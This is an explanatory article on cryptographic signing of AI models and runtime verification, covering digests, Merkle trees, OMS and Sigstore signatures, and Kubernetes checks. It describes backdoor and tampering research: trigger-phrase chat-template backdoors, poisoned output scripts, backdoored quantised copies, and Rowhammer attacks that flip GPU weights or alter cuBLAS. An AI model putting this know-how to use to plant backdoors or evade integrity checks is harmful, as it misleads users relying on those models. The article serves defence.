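# Signing AI models and verifying them at runtime to detect tampering

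## What do hashes, signatures and attestations prove about a model?

An AI model is stored as a set of files. The largest hold its weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. The company that trained the model uploads the files to a download site, and other companies copy them to their servers, where a program loads them into memory and answers requests. Somebody could alter the files at any point along the way. Model signing is a way to detect such changes. The maker publishes a short cryptographic summary of the files with a digital signature over it, and anyone who receives the files recomputes the summary and compares it with the published one. Runtime verification repeats this comparison, or a similar one, while the model is in use, because a file that was intact at download can still change afterwards.

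### What there is to sign

Weights on their own do nothing. A model in service depends on a whole deployed bundle, and a change to any part of it can change what comes out:

- The weights, and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to one task or customer.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. Swap two of the numbers and the model receives a different text from the one the user typed.
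- Configuration files, with settings such as how much randomness goes into choosing each next word.
- Prompt templates, which wrap the user's message in markers and instructions before it reaches the model.
- The serving code, with the libraries and drivers beneath it, which does the arithmetic and passes text in and out.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that editing a model's prompt template can add a backdoor without changing the weights. The template is a small program that runs at every request. The team worked with GGUF, a popular format that packs the template into one file with the weights, tokenizer and settings. They added fewer than ten lines to the template, which insert a hidden instruction ahead of everything else if the user's message contains a chosen trigger phrase. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90%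 to 15% on average when the phrase appeared, with no measurable loss when it did not. The automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest public site for such models, did not flag the altered files.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tampered with the step after the model writes its answer. They altered a script that handles the output and a configuration file that the script reads, and the change worked with fifteen models. This is expected, since a script that handles the answer can rewrite it. The more useful finding is that the change is hard to spot by inspecting either file alone, because the script acts only when values it computes match values stored in the configuration file.

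A signature over the weights would have stayed valid in both experiments. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that software libraries create the same problem, because a compromise in any of them can affect the model, and current checks cover the model file but not the environment it runs in.

### Digests and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line configuration file or 500 gigabytes of weights. The definitions in *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, list three things that must be infeasible: finding an input that produces a given digest, finding a second input with the same digest as a given input, and finding any two different inputs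 that share a digest.

Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance protect against different attackers. Someone who wants to pass off a changed file as the original has to match the original's published digest, which for SHA-256 takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries by brute force. A dishonest model maker has an easier task, because the maker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one together and only needs their digests to match. That takes about 2¹²⁸ tries, which is still infeasible.

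A digest helps detect tampering only if it arrives through a more secure channel than the file. Anyone who controls a download site can replace both the file and the digest printed beside it. A mismatch also doesn't show what changed, because altering one bit changes the digest as thoroughly as substituting a completely different model.

For very large files a single digest is also clumsy, since one changed byte means hashing everything again. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose someone cuts a file of weights into four blocks:

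```
            k
          /   \
        g       h
       / \     / \
      a   b   c   d
      |   |   |   |
      1   2   3   4      (blocks of the file)
```

Here *a* is the digest of block 1, *b* of block 2, and so on. Joining *a* and *b* and hashing the result gives *g*, joining *c* and *d* gives *h*, and joining *g* and *h* gives the root, *k*. If block 3 changes, only *c*, *h* and *k* need recomputing. This saves little work with four blocks, but with 2²⁰ blocks (about a million), one changed block means recomputing only 21 of about two million digests.

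The tree can also be used to check one block without the others. Someone who has block 3 and trusts the root, *k*, needs only *d* and *g*. They hash the block to get *c*, combine *c* with *d* to get *h*, combine *h* with *g*, and compare the result with *k*.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs, give the exact definition, which includes a detail that is easy to leave out. Before hashing, a block gets the byte 0 in front of it and a pair of digests gets the byte 1:

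leaf = H(0x00 ‖ block), node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

where ‖ means "joined to". Without those bytes, a two-block file consisting of *a*‖*b* and *c*‖*d* would have the same root as the real four-block file.

### Signatures, certificates and logs

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. A program lists the model's files (weights, configuration, tokenizer) with the digest of each, then signs this list, called a manifest, so that one signature covers every file on it. The signer computes *s* = Sign(private key, manifest), and anyone can run Verify(public key, manifest, *s*), which returns true or false. The scheme is secure as long as nobody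 without the private key can produce an *s* that passes verification for a manifest the key's owner never signed.

That condition depends on mathematical assumptions, and for some schemes those assumptions look weaker than they did a year ago. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) announced, jointly with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the affected family is elliptic-curve cryptography, which many signature schemes use. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. Hash functions such as SHA-256 do not rely on elliptic curves, so if the report is right, digests remain secure but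 elliptic-curve signatures over them need replacing.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key matching the public key signed the manifest. Identifying that holder requires a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. Most certificates are signed by certificate authorities, which are organisations that check identities. An authority's own key may have a certificate from another authority, and the chain ends at a key the verifier already trusts.

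Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists the options for signing models. With a bare key, the verifier must get the public key by some trustworthy route. A self-signed certificate adds structure and a name, but the signer wrote the name. If an outside authority signs the certificate, the certificate is as trustworthy as that authority's key. Websites depend on authorities in the same way. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the browser is due to stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 elliptic-curve keys from 15 March 2027. Every website whose certificate leads back to such a key will need a new certificate, whatever kind of key the website itself uses.

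Authorities also make mistakes and sometimes certify the wrong party. A transparency log is a public record of certificates or signatures that accepts new entries and never drops old ones. It is a Merkle tree, so anyone who kept an earlier root can check that the present log still contains everything the earlier one did. When a log grows from four entries to seven, this check requires one extra digest. Laurie and colleagues note that a log lets the people named in certificates find bad ones if they monitor it, but does not prevent those certificates from being issued. They also note that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people.

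A public log of model signatures seems to make it possible to detect when users are given different models under the same name, provided somebody checks the log. Google makes a stronger claim in the post that launched the first stable version of its model signing library. It recommends Sigstore, a set of signing tools with a public log, and argues that logging makes it impossible to give users different models in this way.

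### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" has two different meanings in security. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, warns against confusing them.

In supply chains, an attestation (more clearly, a "signed claim") is a signed statement about an artefact. A signature alone on a file might mean "I made this" or "I tested this", so the signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning beforehand. A signed claim includes the meaning. It contains a subject (the file's digest), a predicate (what the signer asserts about the file) and a signature over both. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides claims about models into claims about integrity ("this model has this digest"), provenance ("this process made it from these inputs") and properties, such as a test score.

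The other kind, hardware attestation, concerns a running machine. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how a computer builds an attestation as it starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) by recording its digest, then hands over control to it. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system in the same way. The machine signs these measurements with a key that a chip protects and sends them to a remote verifier, which compares them with the expected values. Someone relying on the machine then decides how to act on the result. For example, a device manufacturer might release the key to an encrypted model only to devices that pass.

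That example protects the model's secrecy. A hardware attestation covers the weights only if something on the machine measured them, but the chain just described stops at the operating system. A signed claim about a file can still hold for that file years later, while a hardware attestation describes one machine at one time.

### Unchanged, known source, known process, safe

Someone who calls a model "verified" may mean that the files are unchanged, that they come from a known source, that a known process made them, or that the model is safe. Hashes, signatures and attestations support some of these claims much better than others.

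| Tool | Unchanged | Known source | Known process | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest from a trusted place | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, since signing | Yes, if the verifier knows whose key it is | No | No |
| Certificate | No | Puts a name to the key | No | No |
| Transparency log | No | Helps owners find signatures they did not make | No | No |
| Signed claim | Yes, for the files whose digests it lists | Identifies who made the claim | Yes, if the signer is honest and the record complete | Evidence only, such as a test score |
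| Hardware attestation | For whatever the machine measured, when it measured it | No | Can show which program ran, if the process ran on such hardware | No |

Google (2023) compared training a model to building software, with the training data as a dependency. On that view, a record of how a model was trained should identify the data and code used and the system that ran the training.

Quantised models show that verifying a file's source doesn't verify the process that produced it. People who run models on their own hardware typically use a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits, often about four each, to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that whoever does the rounding, usually a third party, can sign a copy with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off) just as validly as a faithful one. To check the process,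 an outsider has to repeat the rounding and get the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. They found usable files in 198, but none of the repositories recorded enough information to repeat the rounding exactly.

The zero is partly due to the format, which has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type. When the two researchers supplied two missing settings themselves, 7 of 8 files from four repositories were bit-for-bit identical. The process can therefore be checked in principle, at least for recent files, but the publishers do not release the information needed to do so.

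The maker of a harmful model could sign it and log the signature, and every check of integrity and source would pass. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an attack that trains a model to leak data, with the behaviour stored in the weights. Safe file formats and file scanners guard against code that runs when the file loads, but not against harmful behaviour in the weights, which looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A signed test result shows who vouches for the score, but the test can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try.

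### Who could alter a model, and when

According to Google, making an AI application takes at least three stages, often at different companies. One team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular job), and a third builds it into a product. Model hubs, which are public sites or internal servers that store models for others to download, sit between these stages.

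Before a model is published, the main threat is insiders with access to the training data, the code or the finished weights. If the model is first signed at publication, an insider can alter it between the end of training and the signing, so CoSAI wants it signed as early as possible and again at publication. Neither signature protects against someone who corrupts the training itself, and Google's guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

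A model hub's staff, or anyone who has broken into the hub, could swap the files. Signing removes this risk for users who check the signature against the maker's key, but not for the many who download somebody else's conversion, so CoSAI's claim that the risk is "completely eliminated" is too broad. Makers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the quantised files. Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues.

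When a model runs on a rented server, the cloud operator controls the disks, the operating system and normally the memory. The exception is a model running in a trusted execution environment, whose memory the hardware isolates even from the operator. Another tenant (a customer using the same physical machine) has no permission to access the model but may share its memory chips, and some attacks can flip bits in another tenant's memory.

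An outside intruder can gain any insider's access by stealing their credentials. An intruder with an engineer's password can do whatever that engineer can, and one with a signing key can put a valid signature on altered files.

CoSAI advises users to verify a model as late as possible, ideally just before a program loads it from disk into memory. After loading, the copy in memory that serves requests can stop matching the manifest even if the files on disk still match it.

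## How is a model signed, and how is the signature checked?

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format sets out what a model's manifest contains and how to sign it. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer wrote the `model_signing` library before the specification. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the library's first stable version on 4 April 2025. In June the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published the format separately, so that other programs could read and write the same signatures. Version 1.1.1 of the library came out on 10 October 2025 (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025), and the official documentation still described that version in June 2026.

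### From a folder to a signature file

A small model might consist of four files: `model.safetensors` (the weights), `tokenizer.json`, `config.json` and `generation_config.json` (settings for choosing words). The signing program first hashes every file. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, SHA-256 is the default, and this step is usually the slowest because the program has to read the whole model from disk. For a big model, the signer can have the program split the files into 1 GB pieces, called shards, and hash several at once. This makes the manifest only slightly longer, since a 500 GB model produces about 500 digests of 32 bytes each, or 16 kilobytes in total.

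The manifest lists each file's path within the folder alongside the file's digest. The program sorts this list so that two people with the same files get the same result, because operating systems don't all return a folder's files in the same order. It then hashes the digests together in sorted order to produce the root digest, which identifies the whole model.

The manifest goes into an in-toto statement. in-toto is a format for signed claims, with the subject and predicate described earlier. In OMS the subject is the model with its root digest, and the predicate holds the file list and the settings needed to repeat the hashing. With invented and shortened digests, the statement for the small model looks roughly like this:

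```
subject:    tiny-model                sha256  e41b…   (root digest)
predicate:  model signature, version 1.0
            hashing: whole files, sha256
            ignored: .git  .gitattributes  .github  .gitignore
            config.json               sha256  3f9a…
            generation_config.json    sha256  c027…
            model.safetensors         sha256  b71c…
            tokenizer.json            sha256  08e2…
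```

(Sigstore's package page describes an earlier layout, in which every file is a subject of its own.)

The program writes the statement as JSON, a text format in which the same data can have different spacing and therefore different bytes. That is awkward for signatures, which cover exact bytes. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) gets around the problem by carrying the signed bytes along unchanged, so nobody has to regenerate them. The signer signs the following string, with a space between the parts:

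DSSEv1, length of type, type, length of statement, statement

For a statement of 900 bytes, the string begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 900`, and the statement follows. Because the signature covers the type and both lengths, an attacker can't pass the same bytes off as another kind of message. The extra 0 and 1 bytes in a Merkle tree prevent a similar confusion.

Finally, the program puts the envelope into a file, normally `model.sig`, together with information for checking the signature. The result is called a Sigstore bundle, even when the signer didn't use Sigstore's services. For a Sigstore signature, the bundle contains the certificate and the details of the log entry, while for the other methods it contains the certificate chain or an identifier for the public key.

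A single signature covers the whole folder because files signed separately could all have valid signatures even if the maker never released them together, such as new weights with last year's tokenizer. Red Hat lists this as a drawback of per-file signing. Its case against the other traditional method, signing the model as one large package, is only partly convincing. Red Hat objects that any small change then requires a new signature, but so does a change to any file listed in a manifest. A manifest does avoid the need to repackage the model, and it lets someone who needs only the tokenizer check it without downloading the weights.

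The signature is "detached", meaning it sits in its own file, so the model's files don't change and software without OMS support can still load them. Other people can also add claims about the model later without changing it, using the root digest to identify it. Ralph Bean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, follows a model from its maker through a public hub to a company that approves and tests it. Along the way, people add a build record, a list of components and a test result, all with the root digest as their subject. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the root digest, so a fine-tuned model needs a new signature.

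### Bare keys, certificates and Sigstore

The manifest is the same for every signing method, but the methods differ in what the signer has to protect and what the verifier has to know.

| | Bare key | Organisation's certificates | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer protects | A long-lived private key | Long-lived private keys, including the authority's | A login account or build system |
| Verifier supplies | The public key | The root certificate | An identity and its login provider |
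| Public record of signing | No | No | Yes, on the public service |

Signing with a bare key needs no outside service, and the signer can keep the key in a hardware device that signs without releasing it. But the signer can't replace the key without getting a new public key to every user. Replacing it may soon be necessary, because the library's bare keys are elliptic-curve keys, which have been in doubt since the December report. With certificates, users trust one root, and the organisation can issue new keys under it without contacting them. This suits a company that already runs its own certificate authority and signs models for its own staff, but outsiders have less reason to trust its root.

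Either way, someone has to keep a private key secret for years. Google recommends Sigstore mainly because the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. With Sigstore, much of that work becomes protecting the developer's login account, which thieves can also target.

### One signing event with Sigstore

Suppose an engineer with the address ada@example.com signs the small model.

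1. The program hashes the files and builds the statement. It does this before asking for a certificate, so a large model doesn't use up the certificate's short life.
2. A browser window opens, and the engineer logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider returns an identity token, a short-lived signed message confirming that she controls the account.
3. The program generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to ada@example.com for about ten minutes.
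4. The program signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. In return it gets a Merkle-tree proof that the log contains the entry.
6. The program writes the signature, the certificate, the proof and a trusted timestamp to `model.sig`.

The certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads the model, but it only needs to have been valid when the engineer signed. The verifying program checks that the certificate leads back to Sigstore's root, that the timestamp falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, that the proof of the log entry is correct, and that the signature matches the key in the certificate. No signing key remains on the engineer's laptop for a thief to steal later.

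The log is partly a safeguard against insiders. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that it helps a company catch an employee who releases a model under the company's name without permission. But the company has to monitor the log for entries under its own identities, and Sigstore was still developing a tool for this when it released version 1.1.1.

A build system can log in instead of a person. On GitHub's automation service, for example, the identity is the location of the script that ran, including its repository and branch, so a verifier can accept only models from one particular script. Signing through the public service permanently records the signer's identity, such as an employee's email address, in the public log. Organisations that don't want this can run a private Sigstore, which the library has supported since version 1.1.0.

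### What fails when one byte changes

Suppose someone changes one byte of `tokenizer.json` and nothing else. When the user runs the verification command, the program first checks the signature on the statement, which succeeds because `model.sig` hasn't changed. Then it hashes the four files again. Three digests match the manifest, but the tokenizer's is now, say, 91d6… instead of 08e2…. The root digest also differs, and verification fails.

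The error message may be misleading. When Red Hat deleted `config.json` from a signed model in April 2025, the tool reported "Signature mismatch", although the signature was valid and the problem was the missing file. Version 1.1.0 added details of the cause. Version 1.0 had a much worse bug. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, after a failed verification the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed and returned the code for success. A deployment script that checked only the return code would have accepted the altered tokenizer. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

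A more careful attacker would change `model.sig` too. The table shows which check catches each attempt.

| What the attacker does | Does the signature fit the manifest? | Do the files fit the manifest? | Is the signer the expected one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a byte of the tokenizer | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Also puts the new digest in the manifest | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Instead signs the new manifest with their own account | Yes | Yes | **No** |
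| Swaps in an older release with its genuine signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anyone with a GitHub account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so in the third case only the signer's identity reveals the attacker. The verifier therefore has to name the identity they expect. Sigstore's *model_signing* library has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because no sensible default was found. CoSAI likewise has users decide which identity they trust before they check the signature.

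IBM's *Signature verification* gives a command for checking the company's Granite models that names both the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. Naming the login service matters because each service vouches only for its own accounts, and a careless one might let a stranger register somebody else's address. In *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, Li (2025) signs a model through GitHub and notes that verification fails if the user names Google instead.

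Users also need a trustworthy source for the signer's expected identity. If they copy it from a download page that the attacker controls, the attacker can list their own identity there, and a tampered model signed with that identity will pass the check.

None of the checks catches the older release, because the maker did sign it, but it may have a flaw that the maker has since fixed. A user who needs a particular release also has to compare the root digest. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a preview edition of the tool, includes a command that prints a model's digest.

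### Files the signature does not cover

By default, the program ignores the folders `.git` and `.github` and the files `.gitattributes` and `.gitignore`, which belong to Git, the version-control system that many model hubs run on. It also has to skip `model.sig`, which can't contain its own digest. The signature covers everything else in the folder, including the README. If the folder contains a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file), the program stops with an error unless the signer allows links.

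Signers can exclude additional files from the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has listed the excluded files, and the verifying program skips them automatically. This is convenient, but it lets the signer decide which files go unchecked. An attacker can alter any file on the list without causing verification to fail, so the list is worth reading.

Users can also weaken the check with the option `--ignore_unsigned_files`, which allows extra files in the folder that would normally make verification fail. Some extra files are dangerous. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library loads a prompt template from a file called `chat_template.jinja` if the folder has one. Someone able to add that file could plant a template backdoor like the one Fogel and colleagues built, without changing any signed file.

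The developers have not yet decided how to handle other signed claims stored beside the model. One proposal collects them in a single file that grows over time. If the maker's signature covers that file, adding another claim breaks the signature. Bean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, argues that the signature should leave such files out, and that users who rely on a particular claim should refuse any model without it. This seems the better choice, although users without such a rule won't notice if somebody deletes a claim. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, wrote the code to leave these files out by default. It was on hold in April 2026 while the project worked out a more general way to handle exclusions.

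### Would publishing a hash do as well?

Some developers consider this signing process unnecessary because a maker could simply publish the model's hash. For one user and one release, that objection is reasonable, since a root digest from a trustworthy source detects a changed file as reliably as a signature does. Combining digests with a signature is also not new. Red Hat describes operating-system images that come with a checksum file and a signature over that file, and OMS is close to a standard version of this practice for models.

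Each new release has a new hash, which users have to get through a trustworthy channel, but they need to learn the maker's identity only once because it stays the same. After that, they can get the model and its signature from an untrusted mirror site or USB stick. A company can also set its servers to load only models that IBM has signed. Unlike a list of hashes, that rule will work for models IBM hasn't made yet.

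A hash still has the advantage of identifying one exact release, so an attacker can't swap in an older one. It also doesn't depend on the security of anyone's signing key or login account. A company that has tested one version of a model and wants to keep running it has good reason to check the signature when the model arrives, then record the root digest and compare the files with it from then on.

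## How can a model change after its signature has been checked?

A signature check covers a model's files only as they were when the verifying program read them. A later change goes undetected until the next check. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In the textbook case, a program checks a file, closes it and reopens it a moment later, and an attacker swaps the file in between. The gap can be much longer with AI models, because a service may load a model once and use it to answer requests for weeks.

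### A check before the service starts

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that makes the signature check part of deployment. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines. It runs each program in a container, which is a package holding the program and its libraries, and it starts containers in small groups called pods. In version 1.0.1 the tool, called the model validation operator, works like this:

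1. An administrator records where the model and its signature are, who should have signed it, and which login service vouches for the signer.
2. The administrator puts a label on each pod that should use a checked model.
3. When Kubernetes creates a pod with that label, the operator adds an extra container that has to finish before the main one can start.
4. The extra container verifies the model on the storage volume where it is kept. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.
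5. If verification succeeds, the extra container exits, and the main container starts and loads the model from the same volume.

Sigstore's post goes too far in saying that, as a result, "only verified models are ever executed". The following timeline shows why, using the four-file `tiny-model` that Ada signed and invented times.

| Time | Event | Does anything check the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Kubernetes creates the pod, and the operator finds the label | Not yet. Without the label, nothing would check it at 09:01 or on day 45 either |
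| Day 1, 09:01 | The extra container hashes the files on the volume | **Yes** |
| Day 1, 09:02 | The main container starts and reads the files again | No. On a writable volume they may have changed since 09:01 |
| Day 1, 09:05 | The service answers its first request | No |
| Day 12 | An intruder changes `tokenizer.json` on the volume | No. The service is still using its copy in memory |
| Day 20 | The service crashes, and Kubernetes restarts the main container | No. The service loads the altered tokenizer |
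| Day 45 | The team releases an update, and Kubernetes creates a new pod | **Yes**. Verification fails, and the new pod doesn't start |

The restart on day 20 is easy to overlook. Kubernetes normally runs the extra container once per pod, so when only the main container crashes, it restarts without a new check. The problem may also continue after day 45. By default, Kubernetes keeps an old pod running until its replacement is ready, so the failed check blocks the new pod while the old one keeps answering requests with the altered tokenizer until somebody investigates.

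The example configuration in Sigstore's post mounts the volume without marking it read-only, so Kubernetes lets the service write to it. An intruder who takes over the service could then alter its model. Marking the volume read-only is an easy fix, but it applies only to that pod. Other pods and the storage's administrators may still have write access. It is safer to copy the model to storage that only this pod can reach, check the copy, and load that. Some file systems go further and check each block of a file whenever a program reads it.

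If the label is missing, no check happens and nothing reports an error. Adding the label later doesn't affect a pod that is already running. The operator also accepts only one set of verification settings per namespace (a named section of a cluster), which is awkward for a team that runs models from two makers side by side.

Sigstore calls the tool an alpha version and plans to let a cluster refuse unsigned models before it admits a pod. That could prevent a forgotten label from leaving a model unchecked. But an earlier check would also leave more time before loading in which the files could change, and a changed file could be loaded unless something ties the loaded files to the ones that passed.

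### Parts that nobody signed

The operator checks only what the signature covers, so any other part of the deployed bundle can change at any time, even during the check, without causing it to fail. The attack described earlier, in which Arif and colleagues tampered with an output script and its configuration file, is a good test of how much this matters.

Arif and colleagues altered the script to add a harmless banner to the model's answer. They could reach some of the fifteen models only through the makers' online services, and the attack worked with those too, because the script runs on the user's side. The banner appeared in 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the model.

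The altered script had little effect on the answers themselves. On six of seven standard tests, scores moved by less than two percentage points. The seventh compares image captions word by word, so the banner itself lowered the score. A team that monitors its service by running a benchmark every night would probably see nothing wrong. The researchers also uploaded an application containing the script to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning.

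Arif and colleagues then tried several defences, including what they consider common practice, which is to sign the weights or the software package but not the script and configuration file. The banner still appeared in 73% to 82% of answers, a smaller share than before. They attribute success rates below 100% to the way answers are displayed, parsed and filtered. A signature check on the weights can't remove the banner from some answers and leave it in others, so the drop is not evidence that partial signing gives partial protection.

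They argue that signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, because the altered script would no longer match its digest. They did not measure this, but it follows from how signatures work, provided the user insists on the original maker's signature. In their scenario, the attacker uploads a complete altered bundle and could sign that too. An OMS signature covers everything in the model's folder by default, but a script that calls the model often belongs to a separate application, whose developers would have to sign it themselves.

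Arif and colleagues also built a runtime check for cases where the script has to stay editable. It hashes the script at each request, compares the digest with a trusted one, and switches to a neutral display if they differ. It also logs the digest, so an investigator can later tell which script handled each answer. In their test, it blocked the altered script and added less than 0.5% to response time.

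Before hashing, the check removes comments and reduces every run of spaces to a single space, so that harmless reformatting doesn't set off an alarm. This looks risky for Python code, where the number of spaces at the start of a line determines which lines an "if" applies to. An attacker could move a line out of an "if" without changing the digest. Hashing the exact bytes would avoid this, but every reformatting would then require a new trusted digest.

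### Changes that staff make on purpose

Most changes to a running service are legitimate. The company's own staff make them, often several times a week, and many of these changes bypass the model's signature check in the same way an attack would.

Adapters are a good example. A common type, called LoRA, leaves a layer's weights *W* as they are and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

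For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, *B* might be 4,096 × 8 and *A* might be 8 × 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the nearly 16.8 million in *W*, but that small file can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Some serving programs can load a new adapter without restarting, or keep several in memory and choose one for each request. The user then can't tell from a valid signature on the base model which adapter produced the answer. Other programs add *BA* into *W* once, at loading. The weights in memory then legitimately differ from the signed ones, and anyone checking them has to work out what the sum should be.

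System prompts are even easier to change. A system prompt contains a company's standing instructions to the model, such as which topics to avoid. Companies often keep it in a database or on a settings page so that staff can edit it in seconds. An edit doesn't change any file in the model's folder or restart anything, so the validation operator doesn't run. Someone who steals the password to that settings page can change how the model treats every customer, and the model's signature will still verify.

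Library updates usually involve a restart, but the operator checks the model, not the main container's software. If a deployment identifies that software by a tag such as "latest", Kubernetes may fetch a newer version the next time it creates a pod. The update might fix a security hole, change how the program rounds numbers or reads the prompt template, or contain a backdoor. Identifying the container by its digest prevents silent changes, but someone then has to update the digest for every release.

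Approved and malicious edits both change a file's digest, so the digest can't be used to tell them apart. If staff change a signed file without having it signed again, the check fails. If this happens every week, the people who run the service will probably start to ignore the failures or exclude the file from the check. Files that change frequently therefore need a quick way to get a new signature.

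### One bit in the GPU's memory

Other changes happen in memory, after the model has loaded. Large models usually run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once and have their own memory. The service copies the weights into that memory when it starts, and anyone with administrator rights on the machine or control of the serving program can overwrite them. In a series of attacks since 2025, attackers can change the model without either kind of access.

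The attacks exploit a physical weakness called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip restores every row many times a second. Repeatedly reading one row disturbs the rows next to it, and enough reads before the next restoration can flip a bit in them. A program can therefore change memory it has no permission to write to, just by reading its own.

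Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show it on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud providers. They searched four memory banks (sections of a chip), taking about 30 hours for each, and found eight bits that would flip. The weakest bit flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row.

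Eight weak bits in about half a gigabyte of searched memory may seem harmless, but a single one can ruin a model. The weights in this experiment were 16-bit numbers, each with a sign bit, a five-bit exponent *e* and a ten-bit fraction *f*. Apart from special cases such as zero, the value is

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Trained weights are usually smaller than 2, so this bit is usually 0. Flipping a fraction bit has a much smaller effect. The highest fraction bit the team flipped is worth 64 out of 1,024, so flipping it changes a weight by at most about 6%.

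The results fit this arithmetic. The team tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models. Either of the two flips that hit the top exponent bit cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other four models did just as badly. The two flips that hit the fraction changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

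These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different, randomly chosen weight. Even so, eight attempts were enough on average to eliminate more than 99% of the accuracy, and all 50 took about half an hour.

The attacker had to take turns with the victim on the same GPU, and the victim's software had to reuse freed memory in a predictable way. The GPU memory's optional error correction also had to be off. None of the eight bit flips was in the right place to do much damage to models with 32-bit weights.

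An image model that is always wrong is easy to notice, so this attack is better suited to sabotage than to quiet manipulation. It leaves nothing on disk, so an investigator who verifies the files will find them intact, and the service reloads the correct weights when it restarts.

### From one bit to the whole machine

Three groups went further in 2026 by attacking the GPU's page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory. If a bit flips in the right entry, a program can reach someone else's memory, and with some preparation it can rewrite the table and reach all of the GPU's memory. The attacker can then write any value to any weight, without being limited to the bits that happen to be weak.

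In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access on an A6000 to change a single instruction in the running copy of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, in GPU memory. The accuracy of the same five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and their running time changed by less than 7%. Every weight was still correct, so hashing all the weights in memory again would not have detected the change. Checking a running model properly therefore also requires checking the code that uses the weights.

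The same attack then took over the host computer. This is more serious for anyone relying on signatures, because an attacker with full control of the host can alter the model's files, the program that verifies them and the record of what happened.

The IOMMU is supposed to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), an attack called GDDRHammer works only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default setting on many computers. The attack that Wan, Guo and colleagues describe in *GeForge* also needed it off to reach main memory. *GeForge* reports over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a popular desktop card, so the weakness isn't limited to professional hardware. GPUBreach took over the host with the IOMMU on by exploiting bugs in Nvidia's driver, which used data from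 the GPU without checking it.

All of these attacks required error correction to be off. For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with it disabled by default. Error correction reduces available memory and speed. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%.

### What error correction stops

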